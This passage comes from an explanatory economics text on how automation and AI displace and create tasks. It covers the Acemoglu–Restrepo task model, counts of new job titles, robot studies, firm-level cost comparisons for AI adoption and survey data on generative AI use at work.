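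Better tools also leave the labour share unchanged when capital is freely supplied and groups of workers do not compete with each other or with machines for tasks, since machines still perform the same tasks. Acemoglu and colleagues therefore object to calling every technology that people work with "augmenting". One product can both help with existing tasks and create new ones. Design software may let an engineer draw the same part faster and also test thousands of shapes that nobody would have drawn by hand.

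### Why automation can encourage new tasks

In the 2018 model of *The Race between Man and Machine*, inventors choose between automating existing tasks and creating new ones according to which pays better. Let $S_I$ be the number of researchers who work on automation and $S_N$ the number who work on new tasks. The boundary of automation, $I$, and the newest task, $N$, then move at the speeds

$$\frac{dI}{dt}=\kappa_I S_I,\qquad \frac{dN}{dt}=\kappa_N S_N,$$

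where $\kappa_I$ and $\kappa_N$ measure how productive each kind of research is.

People perform the tasks between $I$ and $N$, so their range of tasks stays the same if both ends move at the same speed. If a researcher can automate tasks twice as fast as create them, this requires a third of researchers to work on automation and two thirds on new tasks. Researchers will divide themselves between the two only if both pay equally well:

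$$\kappa_I V_I=\kappa_N V_N,$$

where $V_I$ is the value of automating one more task and $V_N$ the value of creating one.

Acemoglu and Restrepo explain that automation tends to raise productivity more than wages, which makes labour cheaper relative to what it produces. This makes new tasks that use labour more profitable.

Suppose labour costs 20 dollars an hour. One inventor could offer a new service that takes 10 hours of labour and replaces a machine process costing 190 dollars. Another could build a machine that does a different 10-hour job for 185 dollars. The service would cost 200 dollars, 10 more than the process it replaces, so nobody would buy it, while the machine would save its buyer 15 dollars. If automation elsewhere lowers the cost of labour to 18 dollars an hour and machine costs stay the same, the service would save its buyer 10 dollars and the machine would cost 5 dollars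 more than the labour it replaces, so the service would become the better business.

Research can shift in this way even if wages don't fall. Firms first automate the tasks where people have the smallest advantage over machines, so people have a larger advantage in each task that comes next. Each new machine therefore saves firms less than the one before, which reduces the reward for inventing it.

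If automation outpaces the creation of new tasks for a time, these changes in profit can draw researchers back to creating them until $I$ and $N$ again move at the same speed and the labour share stabilises. Economists call this balanced growth because output, wages and the capital stock all grow at the same rate.

### When the correction fails

Balanced growth depends on the cost of capital. If machines are cheap enough relative to labour in the long run, automating the next task is always profitable, and machines eventually perform every task. In the model, the long-run cost of capital depends partly on how patient savers are, because patient savers accept a low return and firms can then rent machines cheaply. Balanced growth also requires that people keep their advantage in the newest tasks and that researchers can find new tasks to create.

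The labour share may settle at a lower level than before. A single burst of automation moves $I$ forward but doesn't make further automation research easier, so the economy can return to its earlier division of tasks. If automation research becomes permanently easier (a lasting rise in $\kappa_I$), it comes back into balance with research on new tasks only once people are left with a narrower range of tasks. AI could automate a batch of tasks once, or it could keep making the next task easier to automate.

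The adjustment also takes time, and Acemoglu and Restrepo stress that new tasks need not appear as fast as automation removes old ones. When they extend the model to workers with different skills, they find that inequality rises during transitions, whether these begin with faster automation or with new tasks. Skilled workers have the advantage in the model while tasks are new, but inequality can stabilise if those tasks later become standardised enough for less skilled workers to do them.

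Even with a stable labour share, the market can automate too much. Suppose a worker earns 25 dollars an hour, but the best alternative use of their time is worth only 18. The gap might exist because of a union agreement, or because the employer pays extra to keep staff motivated. If a machine can do the work for 22 dollars an hour, the firm saves 3 dollars an hour by using it. But society loses 4, because it spends 22 dollars' worth of resources to free labour worth 18. Inventors have the same incentive to automate, because they can charge firms for saving the full 25 dollars. Research is therefore biased towards automation wherever wages exceed the value of workers' next-best option, and the correction through cheaper labour does not remove this bias.

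### Counting new job titles

Historical records of the tasks people did are sparse, so economists count job titles instead. Jeffrey Lin pioneered the method in a 2011 paper. He compared successive editions of official US lists of job titles and counted the titles that appeared only in the later edition as new work.

Autor and colleagues applied this method to the years 1940 to 2018. Americans describe their job on census forms in their own words, and Census Bureau staff match each description to an index of about 35,000 titles. When staff repeatedly see a title that isn't in the index, they bring it to managers, who add it if it is distinct and common enough. The index gained "Airplane designer" in 1950, "Mental-health counselor" in 1970 and "Artificial intelligence specialist" in 2000. Autor and colleagues did not count titles that only reworded existing ones, such as "Software applications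 developer" when the index already had "Software developer".

An occupation can exist for a long time before the index includes it. Orville and Wilbur Wright gave their occupation as "Inventor, aeroplane" in the 1910 census, four decades before "Airplane designer" appeared in the index. To check the timing more generally, Autor and colleagues looked up the titles in digitised books. The typical new title entered the index in the decade when its use in books peaked or the decade before.

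Autor and colleagues estimate that about 60 percent of Americans employed in 2018 worked under job titles that the Census Bureau had added since 1940. The share was 74 percent among professionals and 46 percent in production work. These figures are approximate because the bureau does not publish the number of workers under each title. If 50 of an occupation's 200 titles are new and it employs a million people, they count 250,000 of them as doing new work. They tested this method with the full 1940 census records, which show individual titles. Occupations with more new titles did have more workers in those titles, but the number of workers rose less than in proportion. The method may therefore overstate new work where new titles are most common. However, the bureau rarely removes obsolete titles, which inflates the total number of titles and lowers the estimate.

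Without new tasks, many of the people in the 60 percent would still have had work under older titles. The index keeps obsolete titles, so it can't show how much old work disappeared.

The occupations that gained new job titles changed around 1980. In the four decades before, new work appeared in roughly the same occupations as existing work, including much middle-paid production and clerical work. Afterwards, it appeared mainly in highly paid professional occupations and, to a lesser extent, in low-paid services. Among college-educated workers, new professional work fully offset the decline in new middle-paid work. Among workers without a college education, new low-paid work in personal and health services offset most of the decline.

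Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate that about half of US employment growth between 1980 and 2015 was in occupations whose job titles or tasks changed. This figure counts all the growth in those occupations, including people doing old tasks. Some of these occupations would have grown anyway, as nursing does when a population ages.

Acemoglu and colleagues used Lin's data to measure new job titles in 300 occupations. Occupations where the share of new titles was 10 percentage points higher had wage payments that grew 0.4 percentage points a year faster between 1980 and 2016, which adds up to a wage bill about 15 percent larger over the whole period. Their calculation assumes that new titles reflect new tasks and that the new work is spread evenly among the people in the occupation. It also assumes that every new title adds the same amount of new work, so a title soon held by 100,000 people counts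 the same as one held by 500.

### Using patents to find the causes

To see where new job titles come from, Autor and colleagues compared the text of US patents issued between 1920 and 2018 with descriptions of occupations. They converted the texts into numerical representations of their meaning and kept the closest 15 percent of matches. They counted a patent as automation if it resembled the tasks workers performed, and as augmentation if it resembled the job titles in the census index, which describe what an occupation produces.

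A 1976 patent for automatic mail processing counted as automation for mail handlers, while a 1999 patent for strengthening fingernails counted as augmentation for workers in personal appearance. Augmentation here means an innovation that improves or widens what an occupation offers. It differs from the labour-augmenting tools discussed above, which help people do the same tasks faster.

Occupations with 10 percent more augmentation patents gained new titles about 1.8 percent faster over a decade. Automation patents had no clear relationship with the growth of new titles after accounting for augmentation. The two kinds of patent often affect the same occupations, which makes their effects hard to separate. To get better evidence of causation, Autor and colleagues used breakthrough patents from two decades earlier to predict later patents. They again found that augmentation led to new titles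 and automation did not.

Demand, as well as invention, affected how many new titles an occupation gained. Occupations more exposed to Chinese imports gained fewer after 1990, although the same occupations had shown no clear shortfall in the previous two decades. Occupations gained more when changes in the population's age structure increased their number of customers. Demand helps explain new titles among waiters, housekeepers and practical nurses, whereas augmentation patents explain more of those among electrical engineers and computer analysts.

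Patents are an imperfect record of innovation because firms keep some inventions secret and others never qualify for a patent. Matching patents to occupations also stretches the meaning of automation. Autor and colleagues' program linked a 1979 patent for a wash-and-wear coat to laundry workers, though such a coat reduces the need for laundry work rather than having a machine do it.

These results do not test the correction in the 2018 model either. In that model, automation makes labour cheaper across the whole economy, which would encourage new tasks in every occupation at once. A comparison between occupations cannot detect this effect. The model could therefore be right even though, after accounting for augmentation, automation patents did not help predict which occupations gained new titles.

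### Finding new tasks in old jobs

Counts of job titles miss new tasks that workers take on under an old title, as when a radiologist starts guiding biopsies. Researchers can look for such changes in O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations, which lists the tasks in each occupation. It also has a separate list of emerging tasks, which workers and occupational experts report but the standard descriptions do not yet include.

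The list covers far fewer years than the census index, and it does not show how many people do each emerging task or for how many hours. The department also updates different occupations at different times, so a cluster of new entries may reflect a recent survey of an occupation more than a recent change in its work.

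## How have displacement and reinstatement balanced out in the past?

US farming mechanised quickly in the second half of the nineteenth century, as horse-powered reapers, harvesters and ploughs took over work people had done by hand. The labour share in agriculture fell from 33 percent in 1850 to 17 percent in 1910. Industry grew, and its labour share rose from 47 percent in 1850 to 55 percent in 1890. Factories and railways hired machinists, engineers, repairmen, conductors and managers, often for work that had barely existed before. Acemoglu and Restrepo treat this as displacement in one part of the economy and reinstatement in another. A composition effect also raised labour demand, because spending moved from agriculture to sectors that paid more of their value added to workers.

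The farm figures count only wages, but many farmers worked for themselves, and part of their income was pay for their own labour. With that income included, the labour share between 1900 and 1910 was 45 to 55 percent in agriculture instead of 18, and 70 percent in the whole economy instead of 47. This correction roughly halves the gap between farming and the rest of the economy, which makes the composition effect smaller. It matters less for the fall in the labour share within agriculture, because proprietors' share of income stayed roughly constant in each sector.

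### Splitting up the growth of the wage bill

No statistic records how many tasks an industry automated in a given year or how many it created. Acemoglu and Restrepo therefore infer both from the wage bill, which they divide by population so that a growing population does not look like rising demand for labour. If $\chi_i$ is the share of industry $i$ in GDP and $\ell_i$ its share of all wages, the percentage change in the wage bill is

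$$d\ln(WL)=d\ln Y+\sum_i\frac{s_{L,i}}{s_L}\,d\chi_i+\sum_i\ell_i\,d\ln s_{L,i}.$$

The first term is the productivity effect, which they measure as the growth of GDP per person. The second is the composition effect. The last term adds up the changes in labour shares within industries. According to the labour-share formula given earlier, these changes come from either substitution or task content:

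$$d\ln s_{L,i}=(1-\sigma)(1-s_{L,i})\,d\ln\frac{W_i/A_{L,i}}{R_i/A_{K,i}}+\frac{1-s_{L,i}}{1-\Gamma_i}\,d\ln\Gamma_i.$$

The substitution effect depends on how much wages rise relative to the rental rate of capital, after adjusting for growth in the productivity of labour and capital. Acemoglu and Restrepo set the elasticity $\sigma$ at 0.8. They assume technology raised the productivity of labour faster than that of capital, by 2 percent a year before 1987 and 1.5 percent a year afterwards. They attribute whatever the substitution effect doesn't explain to task content.

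Suppose an industry's labour share falls from 60 to 57 percent over five years, a drop of about 5.1 percent. Wages rise by 10 percent relative to the rental rate, and labour's relative productivity rises by 7.5 percent, so labour becomes 2.5 percent more expensive in effective terms. Substitution should then have raised the labour share by $0.2\times0.4\times2.5$, or 0.2 percent. The change in task content must therefore have lowered it by 5.3 percent, or about 1.1 percent a year. If the industry pays a tenth of the country's wages, this change lowers national labour demand by about 0.1 percent a year.

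Acemoglu and Restrepo separate displacement from reinstatement by averaging each industry's change in task content over five years. A negative average counts as displacement and a positive one as reinstatement. They then add up the negative and positive averages separately across industries, using data on 61 private industries for 1987 to 2017 and 43 broader ones for 1947 to 1987.

### From balance to net displacement

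Between 1947 and 1987, displacement and reinstatement almost exactly cancelled out. After 1987, displacement was twice as large as reinstatement.

| Percent a year | 1947–87 | 1987–2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Wage bill per person | +2.5 | +1.3 |
| Productivity effect | +2.4 | +1.5 |
| Displacement effect | −0.48 | −0.70 |
| Reinstatement effect | +0.47 | +0.35 |
| Net change in task content | −0.01 | −0.35 |

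Over the three decades to 2017, the net change in task content lowered labour demand by about 10 percent. About two thirds of the worsening since the earlier period came from stronger displacement, and the rest came from weaker reinstatement.

Growth in the wage bill slowed by about 1.2 percentage points a year, mostly because productivity grew more slowly. The productivity effect accounts for 0.9 points of the slowdown and the change in task content for about 0.3. Faster automation should have raised productivity growth, but productivity growth slowed. So-so automation is one possible explanation.

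Between 1947 and 1987, labour shares changed little in construction, services, manufacturing and agriculture, according to *New Insights on Past and Present Impacts of Automation*, a summary of the research by the US National Bureau of Economic Research. They fell slightly in mining and transport. The earlier balance therefore did not depend on large gains in some sectors offsetting large losses in others.

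After 1987, manufacturing changed most. Displacement reduced labour demand there by 1.1 percent a year, or about a third over the whole period. Falling relative prices for manufactured goods reduced it slightly more, by about 40 percent. An industry can produce more and still earn less if its goods become cheap enough. Manufacturing's wage bill per head of population shrank, although its output of goods kept growing for most of the period.

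The series ends in 2017, before firms had generative AI to adopt, so it can't show whether the balance has changed since.

### What else might explain the falling labour shares?

The estimates of displacement and reinstatement are residuals, so they include anything that changes an industry's labour share and isn't already in the formula. Acemoglu and Restrepo checked whether the residuals at least move with direct signs of automation and new tasks. Task content shifted further against labour in industries that installed more robots and in those that had more routine jobs in 1990. Across 148 narrower industries within manufacturing, it also shifted further against labour where more firms used technologies such as computer-controlled machinery. Task content shifted more in labour's favour in industries whose occupations had more new job titles or emerging tasks.

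These comparisons support the estimates of the net change in each industry. They provide less support for the split between displacement and reinstatement, which depends on the assumption that an industry does not both automate tasks and create new ones in the same five years. Suppose an industry automates enough to lower its task content by 3 percent and creates enough new tasks to raise it by 2 percent. The method correctly records a net fall of 1 percent, but it counts this as 1 percent displacement and no reinstatement, which understates both.

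Using yearly changes instead of five-year averages makes the estimates of both displacement and reinstatement larger, and displacement still strengthens after 1987 while reinstatement weakens. But it also causes more of the random errors in the data to be counted as displacement or reinstatement. The estimated net loss of 0.35 percent a year is therefore more reliable than the separate estimates of displacement and reinstatement.

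Acemoglu and Restrepo got similar results when they repeated the calculation with elasticities from 0.6 to 1.2. The results were also similar for 1987 to 2017 when they used data that include the income of self-employed people.

Better tools for workers can't plausibly explain the residuals either, because they have so little effect on the labour share. Acemoglu and Restrepo find that such tools could explain the industry data only if US productivity had grown several times faster than it did.

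Market power is a more serious alternative explanation. The decomposition assumes that labour's share of value added equals the percentage by which output would rise if labour rose by 1 percent. If firms charge a markup over their costs, workers receive less than that. In the example above, a rise in the markup from 10 to 16 percent would lower the labour share by 5.3 percent, exactly the amount that the method attributed to task content. An increase in employers' power to hold down wages would produce the same pattern in the data. Acemoglu and Restrepo's method allows for some labour-market imperfections, provided firms still hire until another worker would add output worth no more than the wage, but neither case meets that condition.

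They have some evidence that market power is not the full explanation. Industries with larger changes in task content, in either direction, had faster growth in output and productivity. Automation and new tasks should both have that effect, while a higher markup by itself tends to hold output down. But if sales shift to an industry's most efficient firms, and those firms also charge the highest markups, productivity can rise as the labour share falls.

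In later work, Acemoglu and colleagues replaced the residual with a narrower measure, the part of each industry's fall in labour share that they could predict from its use of robots, specialised software and dedicated machinery. These three technologies account for about half of the differences between industries. In several transport industries, the labour share fell sharply despite little sign of automation, so the older method had probably attributed some changes to automation that had other causes.

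Acemoglu and colleagues also estimate that rising markups lowered average real wages by about 3.9 percent between 1980 and 2016. This is sizeable next to the 10 percent loss of labour demand in the earlier study, so markups may account for part of that loss.

### Robots in local labour markets

Studies of a single technology do not need a residual. *Robots and Jobs* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2020) examines industrial robots, defined as machines that work without an operator and that firms can reprogram for different tasks, such as welding, painting and packing. This definition excludes looms, cranes and lifts. Between 1993 and 2007, the United States added about one robot per thousand workers. The car industry had 38 percent of the robots in use.

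They compared commuting zones, which are areas where people both live and work. A zone's exposure to robots depends on which industries it had before robots spread and how many robots those industries later installed. If a fifth of a zone's workers make cars and the car industry adds 10 robots per thousand workers, the zone's exposure from that industry is 2 robots per thousand workers.

A US industry might install robots because of trouble that would have reduced employment anyway, such as worsening labour relations, and the robots could then be wrongly blamed for the job losses. To reduce this problem, Acemoglu and Restrepo used the spread of robots in European countries that were ahead of the United States in adopting them. An industry that automated early in Europe probably did so because robots had become good at its work, regardless of conditions in American factories.

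For each additional robot per thousand workers, the share of a zone's population in work fell by 0.39 percentage points and wages fell by 0.77 percent, relative to a zone with no exposure. This amounts to about six jobs lost per robot, including jobs in construction, shops and personal services, which lost customers when factory workers lost income.

A local comparison of this kind can't give the national effect, because people elsewhere gain from cheaper goods and from profits on the robots. Acemoglu and Restrepo used a model of trade between zones to add these gains, which reduced the estimated loss to about 3.3 jobs per robot. By this estimate, one more robot per thousand workers would lower employment by 0.2 percentage points and wages by 0.42 percent. In a country with 130 million workers, that would mean a loss of about 430,000 jobs. This national estimate depends on the model as well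 as the data.

The zones that were later most exposed to robots had no unusual employment or wage trends between 1970 and 1990, before robots spread quickly. The results also hold without the car industry. Other kinds of machinery and information technology had no comparable negative effects, which fits the distinction between automation and better capital. The main remaining risk is that a shock hit the same industries in Europe and the United States and also led them to buy robots. Acemoglu and Restrepo tested for several such shocks, including import competition, and found that they did not explain the results.

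The small savings from robots help explain why they reduced labour demand. Acemoglu and colleagues take 30 percent as a reasonable figure for the cost saving from industrial robots in US manufacturing, which means that labour cost about 1.4 times as much as the robot. In the earlier example with fixed capital and a labour share of 60 percent, labour had to cost 5.3 times as much before automation raised the wage bill, so by that standard industrial robots were a so-so technology.

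Estimates of robots' effects differ across studies. Acemoglu and Restrepo cite work by Georg Graetz and Guy Michaels, who compared industries across countries and estimated that robots raised productivity and wages but reduced the employment of low-skilled workers.

### Patents and occupations since 1850

Displacement also appears over a much longer period. Liu, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2025), in *Technology and Labor Markets*, used a large language model with web search to describe the tasks of each US census occupation in every decade from 1850 to 2010. They then measured how closely each task resembled the patents of its time. Employment later grew more slowly in occupations whose tasks were, on average, more exposed to new technology.

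The loss was smaller when exposure was concentrated in a few tasks. Automatic telephone switching took over nearly everything operators did, and their jobs disappeared. Software that fills in expense claims takes over a small part of an economist's work and leaves more time for the rest. Liu and colleagues also found that when patents relevant to an industry increased, employment rose across all occupations in that industry.

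These gains come from existing tasks, so they are not reinstatement. Workers spend more time on what machines can't do, and cheaper production raises demand for that work. New tasks may therefore not be the only reason people stayed employed through past waves of automation.

The kind of work that technology displaced also changed. Exposure of manual tasks to technology was associated with falling employment throughout the period. Exposure of cognitive tasks was associated with rising employment at first, but falling employment after the 1960s. Liu and colleagues found no consistent relationship for tasks that involve dealing with other people.

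They also found that technology was already shifting employment away from middle-income occupations by the mid-twentieth century, and possibly earlier, though the shift grew stronger after 1980. Displacement and reinstatement therefore balanced out for labour as a whole from 1947 to 1987, but not for every occupation.

The study's weakest point is its early data. A language model's account of an occupation in 1850 may reflect hindsight, and the results do not hold between 1880 and 1920, when the census changed how it defined occupations. Liu and colleagues therefore rely mainly on the period after 1900.

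### Which workers lost tasks and which gained them

To find out which workers displacement hurt, Acemoglu and colleagues divided US workers into 500 groups by education, gender, age, ethnicity and whether they were born in the US, and compared the groups' wages and hours between 1980 and 2016.

To estimate how many tasks each group lost, they combined the narrower measure of automation in each industry with the jobs the group held in 1980. They assumed that automation affects only routine occupations. If routine work makes up twice the share of a group's pay that it does of pay in the industry overall, the group loses tasks at twice the industry's rate. They measured new tasks by counting new job titles in the occupations where each group worked.

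By these measures, the average worker lost 19 percent of their tasks to automation. Workers without a college degree mostly lost between 20 and 30 percent of theirs, while graduates lost few. New tasks added 22 percent on average, with larger gains for the more educated.

These averages would imply a small net gain for labour, whereas the industry decomposition showed a clear net loss. Much of the difference is probably due to the method for measuring new tasks, which gives every new job title the same weight. The measure is therefore better suited to comparing groups than to judging the overall balance.

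Groups that lost 10 percent of their tasks to automation had wages about 12 percent lower than other groups and worked 8.2 percent fewer hours per person. Groups that gained 10 percent more new tasks had wages 8.5 percent higher and worked 26 percent more hours. Together, these task losses and gains account for 67 percent of the differences in wage growth between groups and 53 percent of the differences in hours.

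The task model predicts that losing and gaining tasks have equal and opposite effects on wages, and the estimates come close to this. They change little when Acemoglu and colleagues compare workers of the same gender and level of education, which removes any general advantage that technology gave to graduates. In that comparison, wages are about 13 percent lower for each 10 percent of tasks lost and nearly 12 percent higher for each 10 percent gained.

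The results for hours are much less stable. In the same comparison, the increase in hours associated with 10 percent more new tasks falls from 26 percent to between 6 and 9 percent and is no longer statistically distinguishable from zero, while the reduction associated with automation roughly doubles. Acemoglu and colleagues describe the employment effects as fairly unchanged, but that is true only of the combined measure, new tasks minus automated ones. Much of the apparent effect of new tasks on hours may come from the general rise in employment among educated women, who also worked in the occupations that gained new titles.

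All these estimates compare groups, so they can show that one group did worse than another but not whether its wages fell. Anything that raised all wages equally drops out of the comparison. The estimates also leave out the ripple effects between groups. Acemoglu and colleagues therefore used the full model to estimate total effects, assuming freely supplied capital and a 30 percent cost saving from both automation and new tasks.

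| 1980–2016 | Share of wage differences between groups explained | Effect on average real wage |
|---|---|---|
| Automation | 55% | +4.4% |
| New tasks | 9% | +7.1% |
| Other productivity growth in industries | 7% | +15.4% |
| Markups | 1% | −3.9% |

In these estimates, automation lowered the real wages of high-school graduates by 4.3 percent and of people who had not finished high school by 8.1 percent. It raised college graduates' wages by 17.6 percent. The losses would have been about twice as large if the affected workers had been unable to compete for other groups' tasks. New tasks raised wages for every group, with larger gains for more educated workers.

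Automation raises the average wage in the model because capital is assumed to be freely supplied. Acemoglu and colleagues also had no direct estimate of the saving from new tasks, so they assumed it matched the saving from automation. Overall, the model predicts that average real wages should have grown by 23 percent, but after allowing for changes in the workforce, they grew by only about 5 percent.

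Acemoglu and colleagues point out two further problems, the first of which concerns the supply of workers. The US workforce became much more educated after 1980, which should have made less-educated workers scarcer and raised their relative pay. Their relative pay fell instead, so demand must have shifted against them by far more than the change in wages alone suggests. Automation explains about 14.5 percent of this larger shift, and new tasks about 2 percent. Around 82 percent remains unexplained.

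The other problem is that hours respond too strongly. Under Acemoglu and colleagues' assumptions about how firms and workers react to wages, a 1 percent fall in demand for a group should reduce its wage by at most 1 percent and its hours by at most 0.5 percent. The estimated falls are about 1.25 percent for wages and 1.4 percent for hours. They suspect the assumption of competitive labour markets is at fault. If automation removes jobs that paid more than workers could earn elsewhere, workers lose that premium along with their tasks, and employment can fall further than workers would choose at the new wage.

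## What changes when the framework is applied to a single firm?

A single firm is usually too small to change wages or the price of machines, so its manager takes both as given and asks which tasks would cost less with AI. If AI lowers the firm's costs, the firm can grow by taking customers from its rivals, which an industry as a whole can't do. The firm also hires people for whole jobs, so automating one task doesn't always let it employ fewer people. The effect on one firm's employment can therefore differ from the economy-wide effect described earlier.

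### Comparing the cost of a worker and an AI system

An AI system costs a firm more than its subscription. *The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (Banerjee, Singh and Bandyopadhyay, 2026) models a firm that assigns each task to the worker or AI system with the lowest cost after allowing for risk. The AI's cost includes a running cost and a fixed development cost, spread over every use. It also includes the risks of unreliable output, regulatory breaches and damage to the firm's reputation. Workers also carry risks, such as mistakes, absence and resignation.

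For a single task, a simple version of the comparison is

$$w+p_L d\ \ \text{(worker)}\qquad\text{against}\qquad \frac{F}{n}+m+v+p_K d\ \ \text{(AI)}.$$

Here $w$ is the worker's pay for doing the task once. $F$ is the cost of setting up the AI and connecting it to the firm's other software, and $n is the number of times the AI does the task. Each time, $m$ is the AI's running cost and $v$ is the cost of having a person check the result. An error that reaches the customer costs $d$, and its probability is $p_L$ with the worker and $p_K$ with the AI.

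Suppose the phone maker's support agents spend 12 minutes on an enquiry and earn 30 dollars an hour, so each answer costs 6 dollars. One answer in 100 contains an error that costs the firm 50 dollars, which raises the average cost to 6.50 dollars per answer. An AI system costs 300,000 dollars to set up and answers 200,000 enquiries, which works out to 1.50 dollars per answer. Running it adds 20 cents, and an agent's three-minute check adds 1.50 dollars. If 4 percent of answers still contain an error, that adds another 2 dollars. The total with AI is 5.20 dollars per answer, so the firm automates the task.

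The same system would cost a firm with only 50,000 enquiries 9.70 dollars per answer, so that firm would keep its agents. A firm whose errors cost 200 dollars each would also keep its agents, because the AI would cost 11.20 dollars per answer and an agent 8 dollars. Even in the original example, the worker costs only 1.25 times as much as the AI, which makes this so-so automation in the sense used earlier.

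The average time per enquiry can also mislead the manager. *The Last Human Gate* (2026), a study of automated reviews inside organisations, warns that the cases left to people may cost more than the average one. If the AI handles 80 percent of enquiries, but the remaining 20 percent take 30 minutes each and already made up half of the agents' work, automation saves at most half of the labour.

Some of the fixed cost falls on AI developers instead of the firm. *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (2026) studies which tasks developers could teach AI by reinforcement learning, in which a system practises a task and learns from scores on its results. Each task needs a practice environment, and displacement depends partly on whether the wages saved would cover the cost of building it. A developer can spread that cost over many customers, so automating a task can be worthwhile even if no single firm would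 pay for it.

In the basic version of Banerjee and colleagues' model, the firm gives each task entirely to the cheapest option, so a small fall in the AI's cost can move all of a task's work to the AI at once. People and AI share a task only if their costs are equal or if the firm must keep some human involvement, for example because of a regulation.

### Why AI use falls short of what AI could do

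Economists often estimate an occupation's exposure to AI, meaning how far AI could perform or speed up its tasks, whether or not anyone uses it. A widely used score by Tyna Eloundou and colleagues counts a task as exposed if a language model could at least halve the time it takes. Adoption is actual use, which can be much lower than exposure, as the cost comparison shows.

Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) measured adoption task by task in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, using a representative survey of Americans aged 18 to 64. Between August 2025 and May 2026, they asked nearly 14,000 workers for their occupation, showed them the ten most important tasks for that occupation in O\*NET, and asked which tasks they did and which they regularly used generative AI for. By May 2026, 45 percent of workers used generative AI for their jobs.

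In more than 80 percent of occupations and more than 40 percent of tasks, at least a fifth of workers used generative AI. But adoption exceeded one half in fewer than 3 percent of tasks, and the highest rate for any task was 61 percent, for reading documents to gather technical information. Some occupations had much higher rates than their individual tasks, such as software developers at 79 percent, because different workers used AI for different parts of the same job.

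Exposure scores explained between 5 and 53 percent of the differences in adoption across occupations, depending on the score. In a summary for the Washington Center for Equitable Growth, also titled *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026), Bick and colleagues report that 16.8 percent of medical secretaries and administrative assistants used AI, compared with a predicted 61 percent. Among special education teachers, 70.9 percent used it, about twice the share that common scores predicted. Some figures for single occupations are uncertain because the survey reports occupations with as few as 20 respondents.

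To explain these gaps, Bick and colleagues assume that a worker adopts AI for a task if the productivity gain exceeds that worker's cost of adopting it. For worker $i$ and task $t$, the cost is

$$\chi_{i,t}=\mu_t+\xi_i+\epsilon_{i,t}.$$

The first term, $\mu_t$, is a barrier that everyone doing the task faces, such as a rule against putting patients' records into a chatbot. The second, $\xi_i$, depends on the worker's skills, beliefs and experience, and the last covers everything else. Adoption can therefore differ widely between tasks with the same potential gain, and between people doing the same task.

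Experience seems to be an important factor in how much effort a worker needs to use AI for a task. People who had used generative AI for at least six months used it for more of their tasks, while age, education and sex explained little. If workers only have to learn the tools once and then find further uses for them, adoption will keep spreading within occupations even if the technology stops improving. But the survey results are also consistent with people who like new tools both starting earlier and using them more.

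The survey also misses some AI use. Workers may not notice AI built into other software, so Bick and colleagues treat their figures as a lower bound. And if a system does a task by itself, there may be no worker to report it. Only 7.6 percent of receptionists used generative AI, but a firm that replaces its receptionists with an automated kiosk has none left to survey, so low adoption among an occupation's workers is not evidence that their jobs are safe.

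### How demand for the product affects jobs

Once a firm has adopted AI, its employment depends on how much more it sells. Economists measure this with the elasticity of demand, roughly the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by 1 percent. In *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, Imas gives the example of a calculator factory whose ten workers each become ten times as productive. The factory needs only one worker if customers buy no more calculators than before, but it has to hire if they buy more than ten times as many.

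For a less extreme illustration, let AI cut the labour needed for each unit by 20 percent and let the firm cut its price by 10 percent. With an elasticity of demand $\varepsilon$, employment is

$$0.8\times 0.9^{-\varepsilon}$$

times its old level. It rises only if sales grow by more than 25 percent, which requires

$$\varepsilon>\frac{\ln 0.8}{\ln 0.9}\approx 2.1.$$

| Elasticity of demand | Units sold | Employment |
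|---|---|---|
| 1 | +11% | −11% |
| 2.1 | +25% | about the same |
| 3 | +37% | +10% |

Imas puts the break-even elasticity at 1, which is correct if the price falls by the same percentage as the labour per unit, as it would in a competitive industry where labour was the only cost. Most firms also pay for materials, premises and now AI, so the price falls by less and demand has to respond more to keep employment from falling. If the price in the illustration fell by only 5 percent, the break-even elasticity would be about 4.4. If the firm kept the whole saving as profit and did not improve the product, it would sell no more and need a fifth fewer workers.

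### Growing at rivals' expense

When only one firm cuts its price, it faces a much higher elasticity of demand than its industry does, because it attracts its rivals' customers as well as new ones. If its own elasticity is 4, the 10 percent price cut raises its sales by 52 percent and its employment by 22 percent. If every firm in the industry adopts the same AI and makes the same cut, none takes customers from the others, and with an industry elasticity of 1, each loses 11 percent of its jobs.

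In *Competing with Robots*, Acemoglu, Lelarge and Restrepo (2020) looked for this pattern among 55,390 French manufacturers between 2010 and 2015. Only 598 bought industrial robots in those years, but the largest firms were the most likely to do so, and the 598 employed about 20 percent of manufacturing workers. Compared with similar firms in the same narrow industry, adopters' value added rose by about 20 percent, their labour share fell by 4.3 percentage points, and their hours of work rose by 10.9 percent, so a study of these firms alone would have found that robots create jobs.

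Firms that competed with robot adopters shrank. Acemoglu and colleagues estimate that when the adopters' share of a firm's market rose by 10 percentage points, the firm's hours worked fell by 2.5 percent, in estimates that give large firms more weight. The labour share of these competitors did not change, which is what the task model predicts for firms that lose sales but do not automate.

Acemoglu and colleagues estimate that robots reduced employment in the industry by 3.2 percent overall. The adopters' own growth added 0.7 percent, and losses from competition subtracted 3.9 percent. The 0.7 percent gain is smaller than the 10.9 percent above partly because adopters employed only a fifth of the workers and partly because the largest adopters grew less.

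The direction of this result is more certain than its size. The estimated loss is 1.2 percent with broader industry categories as controls. Comparing whole industries gives losses of about 1.4 to 2.9 percent, but these estimates are too imprecise to rule out zero. Firms that already expected to grow may also have been more likely to buy robots, which would exaggerate the benefit to adopters. None of the estimates include jobs that cheaper goods may have created in other industries.

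Acemoglu and colleagues also derive when an adopter's employment will grow relative to its rivals' while total employment falls. Let $\phi$ be the elasticity of substitution between the products of different firms, and let $e_K$ be the percentage by which the supply of capital rises when its rental rate rises by 1 percent. With $s_L$ again the labour share and $c_L/c_K$ the cost of labour relative to the machine, the condition is

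$$\frac{1}{(\phi-1)s_L}<\ln\frac{c_L}{c_K}<\frac{1}{(1+e_K)s_L}.$$

The left inequality holds if the saving is large enough for new sales to outweigh the tasks the firm's workers lose, and the right one holds if the saving is too small to make up for the lost tasks across all firms. With a labour share of 60 percent, $\phi$ at 6 and $e_K$ at 1, the adopter gains on its rivals and total employment falls if labour costs between 1.4 and 2.3 times as much as the machine. If the capital stock is fixed, $e_K$ is zero and the upper limit rises to 5.3, the same break-even ratio as in the earlier example.

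This range widens when customers can switch between firms more easily. Comparing AI adopters with other firms is therefore not enough to show what AI does to employment in their industry, and part of the difference may come from harm to the other firms.

### Why a radiologist is more than a reader of scans

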